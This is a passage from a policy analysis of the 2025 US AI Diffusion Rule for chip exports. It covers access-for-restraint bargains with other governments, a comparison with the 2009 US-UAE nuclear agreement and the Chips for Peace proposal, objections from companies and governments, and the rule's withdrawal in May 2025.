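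Since BIS's list of countries that had given assurances was empty, a government had no earlier agreement to study. Governments also had little time, because the allocations ran only to the end of 2027. The United States and the United Arab Emirates took about 20 months to go from a memorandum on nuclear cooperation in April 2008 to an agreement in force. At that pace, a government that opened talks in January 2025 would have finished in September 2026, with 15 months of the allocation period left. A chip arrangement might have gone faster, since BIS could list a country without waiting for Congress to review a treaty-like text.

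### Applying the five-part definition

The table applies the five parts of an access-for-restraint bargain to a government's arrangement and to a company's national VEU status.

| Part | Government arrangement | National VEU status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the United States provides | Up to 50,000 more H100s under licence, and probably eligibility for local companies | Up to 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027 |
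| What the recipient gives up | Some freedom over export controls and technology security; no stated limit on AI development | Training of controlled models outside Tier 1, and much control over suppliers, staff and customers |
| Who promises | The government | The company, with its parents and subsidiaries |
| How BIS checks | No stated procedure | Half-yearly reports, annual security assessments, inspections |
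| What follows a breach | Either government may end the arrangement, and companies may lose VEU status | Loss of VEU status and other penalties |

All five parts were present for companies, so they had an access-for-restraint bargain as defined here. A national VEU received chips in exchange for a promise not to develop certain models, though the restraint was narrow and BIS would have struggled to detect some breaches.

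The arrangement with governments lacked the most important part, a limit on AI development. BIS did not make a training limit a condition of the larger allocation, so a state that promised to guard chips against smugglers would still have been free to train any model it liked. It would also have had no stated duty to regulate AI developers on its territory. American negotiators could have asked for a training limit, and the fact sheet's reference to shared values on AI development might have given them an opening.

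The penalty also fell largely on companies that were not at fault. If Malaysia had ended its arrangement, BIS could have revoked the status of Malaysian companies that had kept every promise, and could even have stopped an American universal VEU from operating there. This gave companies a strong reason to press the Malaysian government to keep its word, which may have been the intention. But because either government could end the arrangement and the rule did not limit their reasons, a company could also lose its status over an unrelated dispute between them.

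BIS did not explain what would happen to the extra allocation. BIS could presumably have taken the country off the list and refused further licences, but the chips already delivered would have stayed where they were, as they would if it revoked a company's VEU status.

### An offer or a threat

An offer lets the recipient improve its position and leaves it no worse off if it refuses, whereas a threat leaves it worse off if it refuses. The natural way to tell which one BIS made is to compare a state's chip access just before the rule with the access it would have under the rule if it promised nothing.

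| State | Before the rule | Under the rule, without an arrangement | Under the rule, with an arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland or Singapore | No licence for ordinary buyers and no ceiling | Small orders without a licence; up to 50,000 H100s under licence | Small orders; up to 100,000 under licence; local companies probably eligible for national VEU status |
| United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia | Licence required, with a presumption of approval and no published ceiling | The same as Poland | The same as Poland |

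For Poland and Singapore, the rule worked like a threat. The year before, their companies could buy as many H100s as they could afford without their governments making any concessions, and BIS replaced this with a quota. Even full cooperation would have restored only part of that access, because the doubled allocation and each national VEU were also capped.

The Emirates started from a worse position. A university in Abu Dhabi had needed a licence for a single server of H100s, but under the rule it could have bought up to 1,700 chips a year without one. A larger buyer gained a published quota. This mattered because a data center company has to sign contracts for land and electricity long before its chips arrive, and with only a presumption of approval it cannot know when BIS will decide or what conditions BIS will attach.

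But the Gulf states also lost something, because under the older rules BIS could have approved 200,000 chips for one Emirati buyer, and the presumption favoured approval. After January 2025, BIS would have refused any licence beyond the country's allocation. A Gulf state that wanted 40,000 chips was probably still better off under the rule. But the rule was both an offer and a threat to a state that planned to become a world centre for AI, because its plans would have depended on its companies becoming national VEUs, and therefore perhaps on its government signing an arrangement.

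The quota would hardly have mattered to many other countries. If a country was going to import 5,000 H100s by the end of 2027, a ceiling of 50,000 would only have made its buyers spend time on licences, and doubling the ceiling would not have helped it.

A defender of the rule could dispute the comparison. Poland had benefited from an American policy but had no right to American chips, and a seller who changes the terms of sale does not normally threaten anyone. BIS also had a reason unrelated to extracting concessions, since it believed that chips were reaching China through countries with no licence requirement. These points fairly answer the charge that the United States acted wrongly, but Polish officials would still have judged the rule by comparing their access with the previous year's and with Germany's.

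Whether the rule was an offer or a threat has practical effects, regardless of who was in the right. A supplier has to deliver on an offer if the recipient accepts, but has to carry out a threat if the recipient refuses. For the United States, carrying out the threat would have meant Nvidia losing sales in a friendly country. BIS made the threat credible by imposing the quota before negotiating, but American exporters would have borne the cost from the first day.

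A state in Poland's position also learned that the United States could withdraw access the state had relied on. It had to wonder whether BIS would tighten the terms again after it signed, and it had a new reason to look for a second supplier. An offer to a state that already needed licences would have raised less doubt.

### When a state should accept

A government that weighs only costs and benefits should sign if:

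value of access − value of the best alternative > cost of restraint

The value of access is everything the state would have if it signed. The best alternative is everything it would have if it refused, including the ordinary allocation of 50,000 H100s, computing power rented abroad, and chips from other suppliers. The state gets the first 50,000 chips either way, so only the extra ones count in favour of signing.

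An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. Suppose each extra chip is worth $10,000 more to a country than it costs, and stricter export enforcement costs the government $40 million. One country wants 80,000 H100s to run finished models for its banks and hospitals. Another wants 100,000 and hopes to train its own frontier model, which it values at $2 billion for security and prestige.

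| | State with no frontier ambitions | State with frontier ambitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra chips it would use | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Value of those chips | $300 million | $500 million |
| Part it could replace by renting abroad | $200 million | None, because it wants the chips under its own control |
| Gain from signing | $100 million | $500 million |
| Cost of protecting chips | $40 million | $40 million |
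| Added cost of promising not to train a frontier model | $0 | $2 billion |

Under the arrangement BIS described, both states should sign. The ambitious one gains more, because it wants more chips and is unwilling to rent them. It also stays free to train models. With 100,000 H100s on one training run, it could reach 10^26 operations in about a month, instead of two months with the ordinary allocation. If the aim was to limit AI development, the arrangement would have been most attractive to the states it most needed to limit.

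Adding a training limit reverses the second result. The state without frontier ambitions still signs, since it gives up only something it never planned to do. The ambitious state refuses because it would gain $500 million but lose $2.04 billion. If each chip is worth $10,000 to that state, the United States would have to offer it more than 204,000 extra chips, about four times what BIS had available under the doubled allocation. The real number would probably be higher, because a country puts its first chips to the best uses and each additional chip is worth less.

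A supplier that trades chips for restraint therefore tends to get promises from states that would have held back anyway. Such promises still have some value, because a government with no plans for a frontier model today might want one in five years, and its earlier commitment could then hold it back.

The ordinary allocation made it harder to get governments to agree to restraint. The ambitious state could refuse every American request and still train a model at 10^26 operations, so promising not to meant giving up a model it could have built. If BIS had allowed only small orders without an arrangement, the same state could hardly have trained such a model anyway, and it would have given up much less by promising. But a smaller allocation would have hurt hospitals and banks in countries that posed no risk, and more buyers there would have turned to other suppliers. Chinese alternatives mattered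 so much to the rule's critics because every usable chip from another supplier makes refusing more attractive.

A state also has to ask whether the supplier will keep its side. If enforcement costs have to be paid at the start and *p* is the chance that the United States honours the deal, the condition becomes:

*p* × (value of access − value of the best alternative) > cost of restraint

If *p* is one-half, the first state's expected gain falls from $100 million to $50 million and signing is barely worthwhile; if *p* is one-third, the gain is $33 million and it should refuse. BIS published the rule five days before a change of administration, so a careful government had reason to choose a low value for *p*. Waiting also did little harm, because buyers in Poland and Singapore needed no licence until May. If the new administration dropped the rule, a government that had waited would keep its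 old access without promising anything.

### The comparison with nuclear supply

States have traded dangerous technology for restraint before, most systematically under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection. Under Article IV, all members keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. They also agree to support the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

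Article IV gives a state that accepts restraint a claim on suppliers, but a weak one, because it does not oblige any country to sell a particular reactor. A Tier 2 government had no comparable claim under the Diffusion Rule. Even if it met every security demand, BIS could still decide whether to raise the country's allocation and by how much.

States also disagree about whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV includes enriching uranium. The United States addressed this directly in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

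The Emirates had announced in 2008 that it would buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of producing its own. The two governments signed a first version of the agreement on 15 January 2009 and a second on 21 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The most notable change, the Arms Control Association reported, was a new Article 7, which bars the Emirates from having enrichment or reprocessing facilities on its territory. In his message to Congress, printed with the U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), President Obama said this turned an Emirati policy into a legal obligation, the first of its kind in a U.S. nuclear cooperation agreement.

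The agreement contains all five parts of a bargain. The United States promises to "endeavor" to ensure that the Emirates has a reliable supply of fuel. Before American exports could begin, the Emirates had to bring into force an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives inspectors wider access. If the Emirates materially violates Article 7, the United States may end the whole agreement on 90 days' notice and demand back what it supplied.

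In the nuclear agreement with the Emirates, American negotiators also addressed several worries similar to those a Tier 2 government would have had about chips. The agreement lasts 30 years, whereas BIS set chip allocations for three and promised to review later ones annually. The United States confirmed that the Emirates' terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, which protected the Emirates against signing early and then seeing a neighbour get better terms. The agreement also leaves the Emirates' rights under the treaty unaffected, so its government could tell its citizens that it still held the right it had chosen not to use.

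The nuclear agreement was clearly an offer, because refusing it would have left the Emirates no worse off than before. American law requires such an agreement before major nuclear exports, and the Emirates had none before 2009.

The Emirates also gave up little by agreeing, because it had already decided not to enrich. This fits the acceptance condition, as does the resistance of Saudi Arabia, which wanted to keep the option of enrichment and opposed the same terms for years. Critics cited by the Arms Control Association objected that the restriction did not apply to other possible suppliers, such as France. A state unwilling to give up enrichment could look for a supplier that did not require it to. The Emirates ordered its reactors from a South Korean consortium in December 2009, but the design relied on American technology, so Washington's consent still mattered. BIS's control over foreign-made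 chips rests on a similar reliance on American technology.

The largest difference between the two cases is technical. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium, as long as someone sells it fuel. Enrichment requires separate plants with distinctive equipment that inspectors can recognise. A data center that trains a frontier model may look the same as one that answers customers' questions, and its owner can switch between the two uses in a day. The Emirates could give up enrichment and keep all the electricity. A state that gives up frontier training has to rely on its own records, or those of the data center's owner, to show that it has kept the promise.

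For AI, the closest equivalent to a fuel supply would be dependable access to the best foreign models through an API. BIS allowed such access, and for most users it would have been nearly as good as owning the model. But the rule did not assure governments that American companies would keep providing it. A state deciding whether to give up a national model would have wanted at least a promise to "endeavor", like the one the Emirates received for fuel.

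### Proposals to trade chips for safety commitments

Six months before the Diffusion Rule, a legal scholar had proposed a fuller bargain between states. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, sets out three commitments that member states would make together:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would ensure that frontier AI systems developed or used on its territory met common standards against catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest users of computing power.
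- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gained most from AI would help the others, for example with cheap access to models, reserved computing power, training or cash.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would act together to keep high-risk AI systems out of the hands of states that stayed outside, using cybersecurity rules and export controls on chips and cloud computing.

An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Experts from that body and from other member states would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

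Each of the three commitments affects a different term of the acceptance condition. Benefit-sharing raises the value of joining, and export controls lower the value of staying out. Common safety rules mean that a state gives up less by slowing its own developers, because its rivals slow theirs too. The Diffusion Rule used export controls and some benefit-sharing. It did nothing to establish common safety rules, since BIS asked companies in Malaysia and Brazil to forgo training that companies in the United States and France could continue.

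That difference also affects how a recipient understands the request. BIS said the rule was meant to keep arms-embargoed countries and other dangerous users from obtaining the most advanced models or the ability to develop them, to leave time for safety work on each generation of models, and to preserve American leadership. A government might accept restraint for safety if everyone else did too, but it has no reason to help preserve another country's lead unless it gets something from that country in return.

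Later American proposals mostly dropped the common safety rules. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment argued for keeping some form of tier system, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. It also argued for using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Better treatment for Poland would have removed the clearest case of a threat to a friendly country. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that would keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

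CNAS also recommended giving partners access to useful AI applications, to reduce their own demand for frontier computing power. This is a less expensive way to secure restraint than offering chips. In the worked example, a state that could rely on foreign models might value its own at $200 million instead of $2 billion, and a gain of $500 million would then be enough to make up for forgoing it. But access to applications would not persuade a government that wants a national model because it distrusts foreign suppliers.

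O'Keefe raises several objections to his own plan. He accepts that chips are a poor match for highly enriched uranium, because they have many more harmless uses. Expelling a country would cut off its chips, which would harm its hospitals and banks as well as its frontier laboratory, so other members might hesitate to do it for a minor breach.

Verification is a harder problem. Nuclear inspectors took decades to develop their methods, and O'Keefe writes that nobody yet knows whether states could check AI commitments at an acceptable cost. He mentions proposals for hardware that could prove how a chip had been used, but a well-funded government might be able to defeat it. Without a reliable check, the common rules would reassure members much less, because each would have to consider that its rivals might be training AI in secret.

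Benefit-sharing could also backfire if a state collected chips or model weights and then left. Access through an API avoids this because the supplier can end it at any time. For the same reason, the ambitious states whose restraint matters most would value API access less than chips in their own data centers. O'Keefe does not claim to have solved this problem, but he calls for political and technical tools that would make sharing both useful to recipients and safe if they defect.

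O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them honestly. A government that runs its own laboratory, or depends on a national champion for its security, would have to enforce the rules against itself or that company. The Diffusion Rule has the same gap because it limited training by companies but not by states. O'Keefe also expects funding problems, since governments have often underfunded arms control bodies, and he notes that some people in poorer countries feel nuclear benefit-sharing delivered less than promised.

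The United States would also need a reason to accept the deal. Under Chips for Peace, it would have to regulate its own leading companies and pay for part of the benefits, and in return it would gain only the restraint of countries that were mostly behind it. An American government that saw AI mainly as a race with China could reasonably decide that this was a bad trade, but one that feared an accident or a stolen model anywhere in the world might think the restraint was well worth it.

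China is the hardest case for the plan. O'Keefe warns that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China were a member, because states that refused the terms could buy chips from China. Admitting China would close that gap, but the other members would have to supply chips to the country that American export controls were designed to exclude, and trust its government to report what it trained with them.

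## Objections from governments and companies, and the withdrawal of the rule

Governments outside Tier 1 had four months to respond before exporters had to comply. In that time, chip sellers and cloud companies campaigned against the rule, while the AI developer Anthropic and several policy researchers defended it.

### What governments asked for

The European Commission responded on 13 January 2025, the day the White House released the rule. In their *Joint Statement*, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, objected to limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that the United States would be richer and safer if the EU could buy advanced chips without limits. They had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped to work with the next one.

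DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, objected that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally. In February, members of the European Parliament debated the rule's effect on the single market. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for that debate, lists the 17 member states left out of Tier 1.

European researchers feared that the rule would derail plans to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers, according to *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, a January 2025 article from Science Business. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the public body that buys these machines, has its headquarters in Luxembourg, a Tier 2 country. On a literal reading of the headquarters test, it would have needed a licence for a large machine even in Germany.

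The commissioners asked for an exemption, citing the EU's existing security cooperation with the United States, but offered nothing new in return. They did not propose stricter export checks in Poland or Portugal, even though weak national enforcement may have been why BIS left some member states out.

Microsoft helped bring Poland's complaint to Washington. The company's president, Brad Smith, went to Warsaw in February to announce a $700 million data center expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published a week later, Smith wrote that the leaders of countries like Poland were asking why they were in Tier 2. Switzerland had a similar complaint. Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote in the blog post *America Last?* (2025) that a draft of the rule leaked a few weeks before its publication had both countries in a top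 group of 20. Glueck also objected that Israel was in the same group as Yemen.

Malaysia and India had more computing power at stake. Harithas cites projections that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. The conglomerate Reliance had announced a 3-gigawatt site in India. If it were filled with Nvidia's B200 chips, the site would hold the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s, nearly 70 times India's allocation and more than ten times the 2027 limit for one national VEU.

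India and Malaysia dealt with Washington directly. In February, India and the United States agreed to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. In March, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his government to monitor shipments of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten regulation of data centers. This was close to what BIS had wanted Tier 2 governments to promise, although Malaysia was responding to pressure over smuggling, not seeking a larger allocation.

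The Gulf states had less reason to object, because their buyers already needed licences before the rule. Harithas expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the new clarity and thought its companies were well placed to become national VEUs. The main Emirati AI company, G42, had agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In early 2025, Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in investment and trade with the United States, and the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. Both governments wanted American chips, but neither pledge included limits on AI development.

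None of these responses included an offer to limit the training of advanced models, which BIS had not requested from governments.

### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

Smith mainly argued that customers in Tier 2 had lost confidence in future American supply and would look elsewhere. He called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared the danger to China's rise in 5G mobile networks. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD made a similar argument, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

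Glueck explained that inferior chips could still compete because buyers can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together. He added that money from customers turned away by American suppliers would help Chinese manufacturers improve with less state subsidy. He pointed to DeepSeek, whose R1 model had performed very well despite the company's limited access to the best chips.

In early 2025, however, Chinese companies had few chips to export. Harithas puts the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. Developers had used Ascend chips for only two of the 263 AI models whose hardware was publicly known.

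Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, was closer. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS in April, gives its speed as 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 12,500 TPP, or four-fifths of an H100. The 910C did only half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's newest product, which matters less where electricity is cheap.

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make vary widely. Harithas cites a projection of 1.8 million by the end of 2025. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China.

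If all 200,000 chips had been 910Cs and Huawei had exported every one, they would have equalled about 158,000 H100s, slightly more than three countries' allocations. On the higher projection, the total would have been about 1.4 million H100s, or 28 allocations. That could have supplied several large buyers in Tier 2, but only if Chinese companies, which were short of chips, had gone without them.

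An episode in Malaysia shows how small the early exports might have been. A week after BIS announced the rule's withdrawal, a deputy minister said that Malaysia would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office retracted the statement almost immediately. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that the administration had dropped the rule just in time. But 3,000 Ascend 910Cs are equivalent to only about 2,400 Nvidia H100s. Malaysian companies could also still buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, so a shortage caused by the rule cannot explain the plan.

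Chinese chips remained a small part of the world's supply at the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in Stanford University's count for the last quarter, chips from three American companies provided 96 percent of computing capacity. Huawei had a small but growing share of the rest. These figures suggest that if BIS had enforced the caps in 2025, most buyers would have had to rent from American companies or wait. They do not refute Smith, because BIS never enforced the caps and buyers had no need to switch.

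The objection is stronger over five or ten years. Harithas agrees that Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in the short term, but he thinks Tier 2 governments might have worked together on simpler chips for particular industries. These chips would only have needed to be good enough for a bank or a factory, not as good as Nvidia's best. He also expected more governments to build on open models, many of them Chinese. But he notes that a sudden shift is unlikely because anyone leaving Nvidia would have to rewrite software and retrain staff, which is expensive.

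Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) also predicts lower demand for American chips. That argument was weaker while Nvidia could sell nearly every advanced chip it received from the factory. In 2026 CNAS still described chip production as a binding constraint on new data centers. During such a shortage, a chip that BIS kept out of Malaysia would probably have gone to a buyer in Texas or Japan, and Nvidia would have lost little revenue. Nvidia would have lost more later if production caught up with demand and Malaysian customers had by then learned to use competing chips.

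### Second-rank status and alliances

Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to be bitter because they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also rejected a common defence of the caps, that most Tier 2 countries were never going to build frontier models. He argued that people resent being barred from a race even if they accept that they are unlikely to win it.

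The published statements suggest that the rule caused offence, but they are weak evidence of lasting damage. The European commissioners stayed polite and threatened no retaliation. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, which gave the same governments a much larger grievance. After that, it would have been hard to tell how much of any cooling in relations with Washington was due to the chip rule.

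Some supporters accepted part of this objection. Anthropic proposed letting countries with secure data centers and good technology controls change tiers or obtain more chips, possibly through agreements against smuggling. It wanted stricter terms for countries with a high smuggling risk. Before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies, such a country would have to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

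Harithas suggested a "Tier 2A" with larger allocations and faster VEU approval for countries that improved their enforcement. Either plan would have given Poland or Malaysia a clearer reason to cooperate. Neither included a promise by governments to limit AI development.

### Whether BIS could administer the rule

Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at Nvidia, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". Glueck counted 168 pages, and Smith counted 41 in the Federal Register. The counts differ mostly because the Federal Register prints three narrow columns to a page.

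Companies also complained that BIS had not consulted them. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reports that trade groups for chip companies and toolmakers wrote to President Biden in protest. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and publish a proposal for comment first. BIS invited comments only after the rule had formally taken effect.

Glueck's more detailed criticisms concern universal VEUs:

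- **Security.** One of the FedRAMP High controls requires data centers to be under US jurisdiction. Glueck concluded that no data center abroad could comply. BIS can hardly have meant to apply this control to an authorisation for building abroad, but a company would have wanted that in writing before spending billions.
- **Shares.** Since 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6, Glueck argued that most Tier 2 countries would get no chips from universal VEUs. This is true only if a company puts the maximum in each country it chooses. It could also put 1 percent of its computing power in each of 25 countries, and other companies could choose different ones.
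- **Risk.** If an American company installed more chips at home for video games, it could export more to Malaysia. Glueck objected that a given number of chips in Malaysia is either dangerous or not, whatever the company owns in Texas.

The last criticism is the strongest of the three if the limit was meant to prevent smuggling. But BIS also wanted to keep most computing power in the United States and partner countries, and a percentage limit serves that purpose well. Oracle had a particular reason to dislike the percentages because, according to Harithas, its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit.

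Smith wanted to remove the tiers and caps but keep the security standards for data centers. He asked that the Commerce Department have enough staff and money to approve companies quickly and catch smugglers. Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS. Harithas thought the exceptions would reduce license applications and free up staff for enforcement. That might have happened once the largest companies had VEU status, but approving them would first have taken a lot of work.

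BIS never processed a full year of applications under the rule, so nobody knows how long they would have taken. The conflicting clauses on allocations and arrangements make the complaint about complexity credible, though BIS could have corrected many of these clauses without dropping the caps or the limits on training.

### Whether the rule would have reduced smuggling

Finkle wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and complained that it covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. Glueck argued that cloud companies own their chips and know where they are, so renting computing power to a hospital or bank creates no risk of diversion. This argument is reasonable for large American companies but does not apply to a newly formed company in Malaysia that buys servers and resells them.

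Anthropic cited several smuggling cases in support of the rule, but some are poor evidence. In one, a company in South Korea helped send 53,000 American chips to China for $12 million. That is about $226 per chip, while an H100 cost more than $20,000, so these were probably not advanced AI chips. In another, a smuggler hid chips in a false pregnancy belly, but according to the news report Anthropic cites, they were more than 200 ordinary Intel processors. Nvidia publicly called Anthropic's smuggling stories tall tales.

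A fraud case in Singapore is more relevant. It involved servers worth $390 million, which Anthropic says were for DeepSeek. Prosecutors charged the defendants with misleading suppliers about where the servers would go, but that charge doesn't prove the servers reached DeepSeek. At Anthropic's figure of about $40 million for 1,700 H100s, $390 million would buy roughly 16,600 of them.

Before the rule, one shell company in Malaysia could have ordered that many chips at once. Under the small-order exception, a smuggler would have needed about ten companies with unrelated owners to buy the same number in a year, and each would have had to sign a certificate. The additional companies and false documents would have given investigators more to find. Smugglers could still have obtained chips this way, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its position.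 The company proposed lowering the limit for orders without a licence but did not suggest a number.

CSIS similarly argues that the rule closed many routes to China but left BIS with the harder job of enforcing it. Harithas adds that the caps would have reduced the surplus of chips outside the most trusted countries, leaving fewer to divert. The rule would therefore have prevented some smuggling, contrary to the objection that it would have done nothing. But a simpler licence requirement and more inspectors might have stopped much of the same smuggling without a quota for every country.

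### The case for keeping the rule

Anthropic argued that computing power was the main thing holding back Chinese AI companies. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power for the same results, and perhaps four times as much once their worse data was taken into account. It also cited estimates that the computation in the largest American training runs had grown fivefold each year since late 2021, compared with threefold for Chinese ones. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese computation would grow by a factor of about 4.6 in three years.

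*Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, by the Washington policy institute IAPS, also cites statements by leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba that the controls were hurting their companies. This evidence supports controls on chips for China, but it is less useful for deciding whether BIS needed to cap sales to Poland or Brazil, because most of the slowdown came before the Diffusion Rule.

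Anthropic's other argument, which fits the worldwide caps better, was that cheap electricity and foreign subsidies could draw large data centers out of the United States, as had happened with much of the chip industry. Anthropic warned that within three to five years Americans might depend on foreign data centers even for training. The requirement that American VEUs keep half of their computing power in the United States addressed this concern. However, Harithas cites data showing that the country already had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that Tier 1 as a whole had more than three-quarters. Because so much capacity was already in the United States, the requirement would have been easy for most American companies to meet, but it was also not urgent.

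Companies on both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia wanted more buyers for its chips, and Microsoft and Oracle wanted to build abroad. Anthropic needed a lot of computing power in the United States, where a cap on foreign buyers could leave more chips for American companies. These interests help explain why each company worried most about a different effect of the caps, though they do not make any of the arguments wrong.

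Researchers gave the rule more qualified support. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* praised the VEU program for encouraging Tier 2 companies to leave Chinese suppliers. CNAS recommended in April that Washington balance its restrictions by promoting American computing power to allies. Heim (2025), of the research institute RAND, asked in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. Smith and the rule's supporters disagreed on this question. Supporters expected buyers to accept conditions because American chips were the best, while Smith expected the caps to make buyers doubt their supplier.

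Anthropic urged BIS not to delay the rule even while revising it, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips before the May deadline.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

Early in 2025, Harithas thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule, because it helped contain China and gave Washington leverage over other governments. By May, the administration had decided against this. On 8 May, Sacks wrote that "the Biden AI diffusion rule must go", according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the same day, Smith, whose written testimony was titled *Winning the AI Race* (2025), said the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI.

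The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal on 13 May, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf. It said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler ordered enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS promised a regulation to remove the rule and, later, a replacement, but gave no date or terms for the replacement.

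The European Commission welcomed the decision. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, repeated that EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. The Commission had asked for this in January and got it without promising anything in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the announcement two days before public comments were due. Its docket had 67 comments by then or shortly afterwards. BIS later listed a regulation called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on its agenda, under the same identification number as the original rule.

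The May announcement did not change the regulations, because BIS can amend them only by publishing a new rule. Baker McKenzie advised companies that, for practical purposes, the 2023 licence requirements applied again and the control on model weights had "effectively been removed".

An order not to enforce a rule protects companies less than repeal does. Kessler or a successor could have reversed the order, and the US government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for a breach. A company that sent controlled model weights to Brazil in June 2025 would have been relying on a press release while the regulations still required a licence. The risk was small, since the government would have struggled to justify punishing a company for following its public advice.

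The withdrawal affected Tier 2 countries differently. Polish and Malaysian companies could continue to buy chips without a licence or a cap. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates lost the rule's benefits as well as its limits. On Baker McKenzie's reading, they could no longer rely on the small-order exception, though its text remained in the regulations, and their government had a stronger reason to seek a separate agreement.

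BIS published three guidance documents on the same day. In one, it warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, could violate US law because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. In its original press release, BIS had stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US law. It soon softened the wording in an updated release, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates to 16 May. BIS was now using legal risk to discourage companies from buying Huawei chips, while removing the caps that critics said would encourage those purchases.

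BIS had dropped its quotas but was still worried about smuggling. A second document listed warning signs of diversion, such as buyers with no clear delivery address and data centers without the equipment to run the chips they had ordered.

The third concerned training. A company might need a licence to supply chips to a data center if it knew that the owner would use them to train models for a Chinese company, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Steptoe notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask questions. BIS could also blacklist foreign companies that did such training, even if they had broken no export rule.

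This limit was much narrower than the one in the Diffusion Rule. It depended on the customer and the purpose. It had no threshold of 10^26 operations, and BIS had stopped trying to keep the largest training runs in Tier 1. A Brazilian company could train a model of any size for Brazilian users, but a data center owner in Malaysia had to be careful about even a small model for a Chinese weapons laboratory.

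### How often critics mentioned the training limit

Almost all of the public argument was about chips: how many each country could have, which tier it was in, and how much paperwork companies faced. The table lists some prominent responses and what each respondent wrote about limits on training.

| Response | Position on the rule | Limits on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, January 2025 | Opposed it | Not mentioned |
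| Glueck, February 2025 | Wanted BIS to start again | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Wanted to remove tiers and caps | Wanted to keep unspecified "AI use restrictions" |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Wanted to strengthen it | Supported export limits on some model weights, but did not discuss the ban on training |
| BIS, May 2025 | Withdrew it | Not among the reasons |

None of the five objected to paragraph 7, which barred VEUs from training controlled models outside Tier 1. Microsoft came closest to supporting it, though Smith may have meant restrictions on adversaries' use of AI services. The table covers only the most prominent companies and BIS, so some of the 67 comments on the docket may have addressed paragraph 7.

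Policy analysts paid more attention to training. Rhodium Group inferred that the rule's first aim was to concentrate frontier training in the United States and trusted countries. Harithas discussed the same aim and expected ambitious Tier 2 countries to resent being kept a generation behind. He also noticed a problem for developers who planned to publish their models. Publishing would exempt the weights from control, but a cloud company could not know before the training run whether the developer would publish as planned, so it might refuse to rent out the chips.

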